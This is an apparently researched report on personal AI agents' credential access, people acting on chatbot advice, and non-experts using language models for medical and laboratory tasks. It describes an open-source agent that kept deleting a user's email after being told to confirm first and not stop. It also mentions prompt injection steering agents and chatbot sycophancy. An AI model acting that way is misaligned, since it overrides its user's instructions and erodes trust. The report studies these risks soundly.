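Personal agents are AI assistants that answer email, book travel and shop while their users do other things. They can't do much without credential grants, in which a person hands over a password, an access token or a logged-in browser so that an agent can use an account on her behalf. She accepts whatever the agent does in that account from then on, whereas a developer who merges a pull request accepts one piece of code, which anyone on the project can read later.

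Every grant has a scope (what the agent can do with it), a duration and a way to revoke it, all of which depend on the kind of credential.

| Credential | Usual scope | Usual duration | How the user revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Anything the account holder can do | Until the user changes it | Change it and end any open sessions |
| Access token | The permissions on a list the user accepted | Until it expires, though many apps renew it automatically | Disconnect the app |
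| Logged-in browser | Anything the site allows without a new login | Until the session expires | Sign out or clear the cookies |

Access tokens usually come from OAuth, a standard way of connecting apps. For instance, the user signs in with her email provider and accepts a list of permissions, and the app receives a token instead of her password. Other services use a separate password for each outside app. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* that OpenAI's plugins for Apple's mail and calendar need one of these app-specific passwords.

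At work, an agent may need permission from both the employer and the employee. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, each user must link their own account to a custom app even after an administrator has added it for the whole company. An employer can therefore offer an agent that some employees have not given access to their accounts.

### One sign-in, hundreds of actions

Giving an agent credentials lets it take actions that nobody has proposed yet, whereas a permission prompt describes a single action for the user to approve. If an agent takes 20 actions a day in an account and its session lasts 30 days, one sign-in covers 600 actions, and the user can't have considered each of them, however carefully she thought about the sign-in.

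In this respect a grant resembles a coding agent's standing permission. But it applies to accounts on other companies' computers, so it can go on working after the user has closed her laptop and forgotten about it. The number of requests is then a poor starting point for an estimate, and time is a better one:

mistaken actions attempted = grants made × average days open × mistaken actions per day of access

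Suppose 1,000 people connect their email to an agent that attempts one mistaken change per 1,000 days of access (these numbers are invented). If each connection stays open for 90 days, the agent attempts 90 mistaken changes. If each closes after 10 days, it attempts 10, even though the same number of people agreed to connect. Further prompts may stop some of these changes, and users may undo others, so the acceptance rate and the recovery rate still matter.

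Much of the effort to make grants of access safer has gone into hiding the password from the agent. In July 2026 the password manager 1Password began signing Anthropic's Claude into websites without showing it the password or one-time code. Vargas (2026) points out in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* that this protection ends after login, when the AI starts working inside the account. Hiding the password prevents the agent from leaking it or using it elsewhere, but not from placing a mistaken order or deleting a message.

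### What Dots can reach, and when they ask

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to "over 4,000 apps" through plugins, and that between tasks it uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps for ways to help. Dots were at first limited to more expensive plans, but *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that they reached OpenAI's $20-a-month tier on December 2.

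OpenAI expanded what users could entrust to its agents so quickly that a survey of what people entrusted to them in July would have been out of date by Christmas. In July, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that the cloud browser did not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments. On August 25, OpenAI added a form where users could type a login. Since December 2, a dot can sign in with a login saved in the user's password manager, once the user approves it. The same day, Plus subscribers in the US got Wallet, which *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes as a way to complete purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

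Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the rules from OpenAI's help pages. The user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI designed Dots to ask before making a payment or a booking, and users have to change passwords and transfer money themselves. Users can have the dot ask every time it needs to open a new website, or they can let it open any site, though OpenAI advises against the second option. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* described an intermediate setting in August, in which ChatGPT checks the address and stops only if something looks unsafe.

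These rules require a second check before the riskiest uses of the access a user has granted, so a dot's access is much narrower than its login would allow. The checks cover only the actions OpenAI considered sensitive, so they could miss an email that reveals a diagnosis to the wrong colleague, which involves no payment, booking or password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A custom rule could cover the email if the user thinks of it in advance.

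Users can revoke a dot's access, but they need to know how. To sign a dot out of a website, a user has to find the browser data in ChatGPT's settings and clear that site's cookies. Disconnecting 1Password is a separate step in another menu. Neither step erases what the dot has already read, so it can retain private information after losing access. As of early December, users couldn't view or delete individual memories that a dot had formed, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stopped further sharing but didn't erase what the dot already had.

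### Ten million Muse accounts

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the US and Canada on September 8, 2026. On October 21, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that a quarter of them used it daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was over $200. The payment company Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week.

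Сизов (2026) writes in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the same call, that Muse makes purchases through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Zuckerberg said Plaid had never seen such activity with its connector on any other service. He also said that connecting email and calendars was a popular use.

People clearly give Muse access to their money and email, probably in large numbers. But the number of accounts doesn't measure how much access users have granted. One user may connect nothing, while another connects two mailboxes, a calendar and a bank. The 10 million accounts could include a few hundred thousand bank connections or several million. Even the 2.5 million daily users might mostly ask Muse to browse public websites.

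Zuckerberg took the email and calendar connections as a sign that users trusted Muse's security. The connections show that users rely on Muse, which isn't quite the same as trusting it. An assistant can't arrange a meeting without seeing the calendar, so a user who doubts its security may connect her calendar anyway.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, which may also affect how often the agent asks customers to confirm a purchase. Each confirmation gives a customer another chance to change her mind, so Meta will have a commercial reason to keep confirmations few and easy. It also has a reason to avoid scandals over unwanted purchases, and it's too early to tell which reason will matter more.

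### Earlier experience with phones

Phone makers faced a similar problem fifteen years ago. Early versions of Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

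For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps used the permissions they had been granted on 36 people's phones. They then interviewed the owners, who said they would have liked to block over a third of the requests. This result is more relevant to personal agents because it compares the permissions people granted with how they were later used. The comparison is limited, though, because an app's functions are mostly fixed when the user installs it, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes along.

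Later versions of Android ask when an app first needs a sensitive permission, which at least gives the user some idea of the purpose. An agent that works across thousands of apps would have to ask constantly if it followed the same approach. One alternative is to let users write a few broad rules in plain language.

### Letting people write their own rules

Yan tested this idea on August 4 and 5, 2026, with 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

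One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model had screened the actions beforehand, approving eight and leaving ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without an approval prompt.

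| | Asked about every action | Model filtered the prompts | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions and rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The rule-writers blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rule-writers and the second group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules saved about seven prompts each but did not reliably save time.

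The late recruitment of some rule-writers doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap was 25 points among the first 94 people, whom the software assigned at random. Only 16 of them wrote rules, and the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

Most of the rules said "ask", and people then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. That rate is high partly because anyone who strongly objected to an agent reading their messages could write "never" and avoid the prompt. But this can't explain the whole result. Even counting those whose rules blocked the action, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule-writers (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who answered every prompt (35%).

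When people used "never" rules, the rules stopped 31 unrequested actions but also blocked 11 that the day's goals required. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any required action, yet only 10 of 35 people chose one. People couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, so it was reasonable not to rule those actions out.

Participants' earlier answers make "ask" rules look even less safe. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them whether an assistant should take certain actions on its own, ask first or never take them. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" about an unrequested action but later wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. In 24 of those cases, they approved the action when prompted. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a $12 insurance policy may seem more sensible in the middle of a trip. But an agent that is free to ask can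 get approval for actions its user had ruled out a few minutes earlier, without trying to persuade her.

All three groups reported a high degree of control, and their ratings didn't reliably differ. A company that judged its permission system by user satisfaction would therefore miss the difference in protection. The stakes were imaginary, and participants might have been more careful with $25 of their own. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones, and a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, but the experiment didn't test either suggestion.

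### When the agent or an attacker misuses the login

A rule only helps if something enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" in her real inbox. The agent started deleting messages anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and the access she had given it allowed deletion. If she had been able to give it read-only access, the same mistake would have been harmless.

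This matters more for agents that people install on their own machines. A company that hosts an agent can require confirmation before a payment, but someone who hosts her own has to set up such limits herself. She may also keep passwords and tokens in ordinary files, exposing them to any program that can read those files.

An attacker can misuse the access a user gives an agent by stealing the credential or by directing the agent that holds it. According to Notebookcheck, a session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser signed in, lets an attacker enter an account without the password or the second security code. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps the cookie on a remote computer that the user cannot see, which protects it from malicious software on the user's laptop. To direct the agent, an attacker needs only a successful prompt injection in a web page or email. OpenAI says its defences reduce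 this risk but "do not eliminate it". Notebookcheck reports that researchers demonstrated such attacks on several AI browsers in August, though not on OpenAI's cloud browser.

Stolen credentials would also need careful counting, because a leaked token may have expired or may open only a calendar, and one person may own dozens. The number of leaked tokens is therefore a poor measure of how many accounts are reachable, just as the number of Muse users is a poor measure of how many banks are connected.

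### What companies would have to log

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published how many users have connected an email account, a payment method or a work system to its agent. There also seem to be no public figures on how many of those connections are read-only, how long they last, how often users approve the agent's requests, or how many of its purchases they later dispute. Without these numbers, nobody outside the companies can estimate to within a factor of ten how much the agents can do through this access.

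The data almost certainly exist. An agent's host has to store each credential to use it, and the services the agent connects to also keep records, as Plaid's remark to Meta suggests. For each grant, a useful log would record the kind of account, the scope, the start date, every use by type of action, and when and why the grant ended. Companies could publish totals without revealing anything about individual users. Those totals would leave out agents that people host themselves, except where email providers and banks count the tokens they issue.

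Scope is the hardest of these to record, because a permission's name is a poor guide to what it allows. Yan had three people label what each of 120 agent tools could do. A method that imitated OAuth's broad "read", "write" and "admin" scopes reproduced the full set of labels for only 16.7% of the tools, while a language model did so for 72.5%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous, so both would probably do better on ordinary ones. Still, a log should record whether a grant lets an agent spend, send, delete or read private data, rather than just the permission's name.

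Measuring what share of its permissions an agent uses would show how much of its access is unnecessary. If an agent can read, send and delete email but has only read it in the past three months, the user has gained nothing from the other two permissions and still bears their risk. A company could offer to remove those permissions.

Time to revocation determines how many grants are open at once. When the numbers are steady,

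open grants = new grants per day × average days open

If users make 10,000 new grants of access a day and each lasts 60 days on average, 600,000 are open at any time. Cutting the average to 15 days would leave 150,000 open, even if users made just as many new grants. Leaving out grants that are still open can make the average too low. Suppose that users revoked 20 of 100 grants after about three days and the other 80 are still open after 90. The average for the revoked grants is about three days, although the typical grant has lasted at least 90. Analysts have to include the open grants, as medical researchers include patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

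A company can't tell from logs alone whether a user has left a long-lived grant of access open because she values it or because she has forgotten it. It could find out by showing a random half of its users a list of their open grants after a month and asking which to keep. If those users revoked 30% of their grants and the others revoked 5% over the same few days, about a quarter of all grants had stayed open only because nobody had asked users about them.

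## Acting on a chatbot's personal advice

A chatbot can affect someone's life without access to any of their accounts, because people act on what it tells them. Someone might ask whether to confront a sister about money, read the answer and call her. Anthropic looked at 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

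In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they slept badly or felt undervalued at work. Then 2,046 participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, one of the most popular chatbot models at the time. The other 256, the control group, talked to it about a hobby or interest.

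The researchers randomly assigned the people with problems to eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether the chatbot had detailed or minimal safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had the person's details and survey answers. Everyone was told to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed it.

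| Group | Said they followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Control, hobbies and interests | 59.5% |
| All eight advice conditions | 75.6% |
| – chatbot could see personal information | 77.7% |
| – chatbot could not | 73.6% |
| – people with the most severe problems | 62% |

Of the three settings, only personal information made a detectable difference. The effect was small and may depend on how a company personalises its chatbot. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with an ordinary one, but the gap narrowed over the following days. One of the two personalised versions relied on memories of earlier sessions, which it didn't have on the first day, so the instruction to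 personalise may have put people off more than anything the chatbot knew about them.

### Why the control group matters

Some people who say "yes" at the follow-up will have done what they were going to do anyway, like someone who had already decided to go to bed earlier before a chatbot suggested it. Others may misremember, or say yes because they think the researchers want to hear it. One answer also covers a whole conversation. If a chatbot makes five suggestions and people have an independent 25% chance of following each, 76% of them will follow at least one and can truthfully say yes.

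People in the control group had similar reasons to say yes, and 59.5% of them did. If those reasons affected both groups equally, subtracting one rate from the other removes their effect. The remaining difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 22) is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6% alone.

Even the 16 points are hard to interpret, because the control chatbot, which discussed hobbies, gave advice too. It made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange without being instructed to. The trial therefore compared advice about problems with advice about hobbies, and subtracting the control group's result also removes any influence the hobby advice had. If some people tried a new recipe only because the chatbot suggested it, the total influence of personal advice could be well above 16 points.

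It could also be lower. Conversations about problems contained more advice, which gave people more chances to follow some of it. And people who have just answered 16 questions about a problem might do something about it without any help. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed another group who spent the 20 minutes thinking about their problem on their own.

### Giving people different advice

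A cleaner way to measure influence is to randomly give people different advice and measure how much their choices differ. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, did this with 400 employees in South Korea. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, saw either a risky or a cautious portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choice.

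The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, going about halfway on average. This means about 77% of all participants moved towards the advice. If the researchers had only asked people whether they followed it, they might have reported a figure close to the British trial's 75.6%, even though the portfolios differed by only about 37% of the difference in advice.

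In the bookkeeping formula, the acceptance rate was about 77% and fidelity about one half. Those figures don't transfer directly to personal advice. A saver can move halfway to a recommended portfolio, but some personal advice, such as to resign from a job, can't be partly followed. People may also try to follow advice exactly but carry it out badly. The pension participants also decided within minutes, with the recommendation still on the screen and only a small bonus at stake. Still, the experiment shows that asking only whether people followed advice can miss large differences in how closely they followed it.

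Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect on how closely people followed it. Their confidence in their own choice may have mattered more. About 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. People who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the recommendation. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some people may have adopted them to justify it.

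### Severe problems and high stakes

In the British trial, people were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still said they had followed it. That is close to the control group's 59.5%, but the control group had no problems to rate, so its figure can't serve as a baseline for people with severe problems. The 62% therefore has all the weaknesses of the 75.6%.

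Luettgau and colleagues also had an AI model pick out the most important suggestion in each conversation and rate its stakes by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. The researchers concluded that users don't adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences.

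This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimate suggested that people were less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and its 95% interval only just included zero, so a modest fall is quite possible. The rating also concerned one suggestion, while the participant's answer concerned the whole conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to consider leaving her job and, in the meantime, to update her CV. If she updates the CV but stays in the job, she may be counted as having followed high-stakes advice. Asking about each suggestion separately would have avoided this.

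### Harmful advice was almost absent

The trial can't show how often people follow harmful advice, because the researchers tried to remove it. A second AI model checked every message before the participant saw it, and the chatbot had to replace any message flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

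Some dubious advice may still have reached people. The filter was right on 96% of test examples, but the researchers had left borderline cases out of the test. The experts whose ratings they used to train the filter also disagreed a good deal about how harmful the advice was.

Removing the filter wouldn't have helped much, since 22 people are too few for a useful estimate. Researchers would have to plant bad advice, which is hard to justify when participants have real illnesses and marriages. They could instead plant advice that is merely poor, such as a study technique that wastes ten minutes, and check whether people follow it less often than good advice. An experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, gives some evidence that they would. People in it seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Their reluctance offers less protection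 against a chatbot that is wrong but argues well.

The trial also used an old model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and chatbots have since become more capable and better at remembering earlier conversations. In the trial, younger people, religious believers and people with more experience of chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice. If experience itself makes people more willing to follow it, the rate may be higher now, but experienced users may instead be people who already liked taking a chatbot's advice.

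### Risky conversations on Claude.ai

An experiment with a few thousand people would probably miss rare but serious cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, from a week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

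A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

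The classification had two main steps. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
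| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

For action distortion, occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions counted as moderate.

Each severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

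These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard for such a rare category. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The first step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Still, severe cases are uncommon unless their true rate is many times the estimate.

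### Potential and confirmed action

The researchers also looked for "actualised" disempowerment, where the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. They found the second kind, actualised action distortion, in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, and the researchers give "it wasn't me" as a typical phrase.

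Those 50 cases are a single cluster, not the total. Software grouped similar conversations into clusters so that the researchers could describe them without revealing anyone's words. The study's clusters of conversations with disempowerment potential mostly average about 55 conversations each, so the figure of 50 probably reflects how finely the software divided the data more than how common such regrets are.

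The researchers' clusters covered 13,172 conversations with at least moderate action distortion potential, about 49 for every confirmed case. This ratio doesn't measure how often users acted on what Claude wrote. Someone who sends an AI-drafted message and is happy with it has acted on it, but isn't a confirmed case because the study's definition doesn't count them as disempowered. A conversation can also count towards the potential if the user asks for a script and never uses it.

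Logs also miss most of what happens after a chat. If 1,000 people send a message they come to regret, and 5% of them return to the same conversation to say so, the logs will show only 50 cases. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could easily have missed the connection if a user complained about the result in a new chat the next day. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actualised disempowerment as a likely lower bound.

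### Why the two rates can't simply be multiplied

The British trial estimates how often people act on advice they have received, while the Claude.ai analysis estimates how often risky conversations occur. The trial was too small to measure how common those conversations are, because at a rate of 0.076%, its 2,302 conversations would include fewer than two with severe reality distortion potential. The Claude.ai analysis couldn't measure whether people acted on advice, because Anthropic's logs can't show what someone did two weeks later.

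Multiplying the rate of risky conversations by the 75.6% would not reliably give the share that end in action, because the ratings for action distortion already depend partly on how the user behaves. A conversation is rated severe only if the user hands over many decisions, which suggests that these users are more willing to follow the chatbot than the average trial participant. Some of these conversations also ran to more than a hundred exchanges, and many of the users were in distress, whereas the trial tested a single 20-minute talk with members of the general public.

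A better study would take a random sample of users who agreed to take part, rate their conversations and ask them weeks later what they had done. This would measure both rates for the same people. Outside researchers could run it, since Anthropic has already let three outside groups study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations from spring 2026.

### Following advice and being changed by it

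Following a chatbot's advice is different from being changed by it. One person may take up its suggestion of an evening walk and otherwise think and live as before, while another may follow none of its suggestions but come away convinced that their partner is a narcissist. The walk counts as one completed action in the bookkeeping formula, but the new belief could affect every decision the person makes about the relationship.

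The British trial found little lasting change in well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't. This was also true in the control group, so people who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

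In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. The rate was much the same in the control group, where people had talked about their hobbies. Without that comparison, readers could easily have blamed the chatbot's advice by mistake.

Well-being is a narrow measure of change, because a person can be content with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief received more approval than average, and those in which a user had acted against their own values received less. People have no reason to complain about a belief they still hold, as they would about a message that backfired. Satisfaction ratings and surveys that ask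 whether the advice helped are therefore likely to miss the harm from false beliefs.

Repeated use may also change whom people turn to. Over the five days of the Google DeepMind experiment, participants felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it was personalised. Afterwards, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so some of these changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly. If the effect is real, it could matter more than any single piece of advice, because people would bring more decisions to the chatbot and accept more of its advice.

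### When it makes sense to defer

People who follow a chatbot's advice may be acting sensibly, so a high acceptance rate isn't in itself an error, as with permission prompts. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not a problem in itself, and Anthropic's summary of their study describes the influence of such conversations as helpful in the vast majority of cases. In the British trial, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen a potentially harmful message even without the filter.

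This also applies to high-stakes advice, which isn't necessarily worse than trivial advice. Advice to see a doctor about a lump could lead to surgery, and one hopes that people follow it. Some participants may have discussed the chatbot's more serious suggestions with a friend and decided they were sound. The trial didn't measure this, so a steady rate of following advice isn't evidence that people failed to check it.

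This defence works best if people can tell when a chatbot's advice is good, and flattery could make that harder. Anthropic reported sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance but 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the British trial, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to say that they had followed its advice. That result was exploratory, and people who seek compliments may also be more inclined to act on advice. But if flattery itself makes people more likely to follow advice, a chatbot could gain more influence over their relationships without giving better advice.

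## Medical and laboratory instructions carried out by non-experts

Most people in the British trial said they were willing to follow a chatbot's advice, but someone who is willing may still be unable to do so. If they leave out an important symptom, misread the answer or make a mistake at one step, the result can be much worse than the model's knowledge would suggest.

Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describe the largest test of this with medical questions. They recruited 1,298 people online to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. The researchers randomly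 assigned them to use a language model or to join a control group. According to Adlam, in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*, there were ten scenarios, the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the control group could use whatever sources they normally relied on.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The people using the models also made no better decisions than the control group. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* adds that tests with simulated patients did not predict how badly real people would do.

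The chatbot may have influenced people even though the two groups had equal results. If it had corrected as many people as it misled, the average would have been the same. Measuring its influence would have required varying its advice at random, as in the pension experiment.

The participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to read carefully than a worried patient. But they had an advantage over real patients, because a doctor had already written down the relevant facts for them. It's hard to say which difference mattered more.

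The models could also score higher on a different kind of test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, and argues that the test's rigid format affected the result. Someone who writes a neat test question has also already done much of the patient's work of describing the problem.

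### Where the answer got lost

Bean and colleagues found three problems in the conversations. Users often didn't know what information the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different questions. And many answers mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

Some failures happened before the model had proposed anything. A man who doesn't mention his stiff neck may be advised to rest, and follow that advice exactly. His fidelity under the four-factor formula is then perfect, because he did what the AI proposed, but the proposal was wrong for him. If a woman gets a list of four possible conditions that includes the right one and picks a wrong one, the failure comes after the proposal.

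The 34.5% combines both kinds of loss. Users would be right about 34% of the time if the model named the right condition in 60% of conversations and they picked it out in 57% of those, or if the model named it in 40% of conversations and they picked it out in 85% of those. The remedy would be clearer answers in the first case and better questions in the second.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot identifies users' conditions more accurately when it interviews them about their symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, which the researchers say is how all the major consumer chatbots work. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final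 list of possible conditions, and were about 28% more accurate on average. In 72% to 78% of the cases the researchers checked, the five conditions these versions listed included the diagnosis a clinician had given.

This suggests that much of the loss in the Oxford trial could be avoidable. Doctors have long relied on such interviews. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what the patient understood or did. A patient given a list of five that includes the right answer still has to choose from it, and users in the Oxford trial were bad at choosing.

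A study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, had more encouraging results. It tracked both what patients intended to do and the care they actually sought. After using an AI platform to assess their symptoms, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. So the Oxford result probably shouldn't be applied to every medical tool.

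### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners acquire manual laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that model parts of that process, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

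The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. They ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

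The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so, compared with five people without them. The table also gives the results for each task, with some success rates calculated from the reported differences and ratios.

| Task | With language models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
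|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the models had no effect. For the core result, the completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people with language models had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

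The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those with only the internet, a significant difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people with language models reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent.

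Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the language models and users in this trial, the best guess is a small benefit, but there may well have been none, and a tripling of the chance of success is unlikely.

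### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

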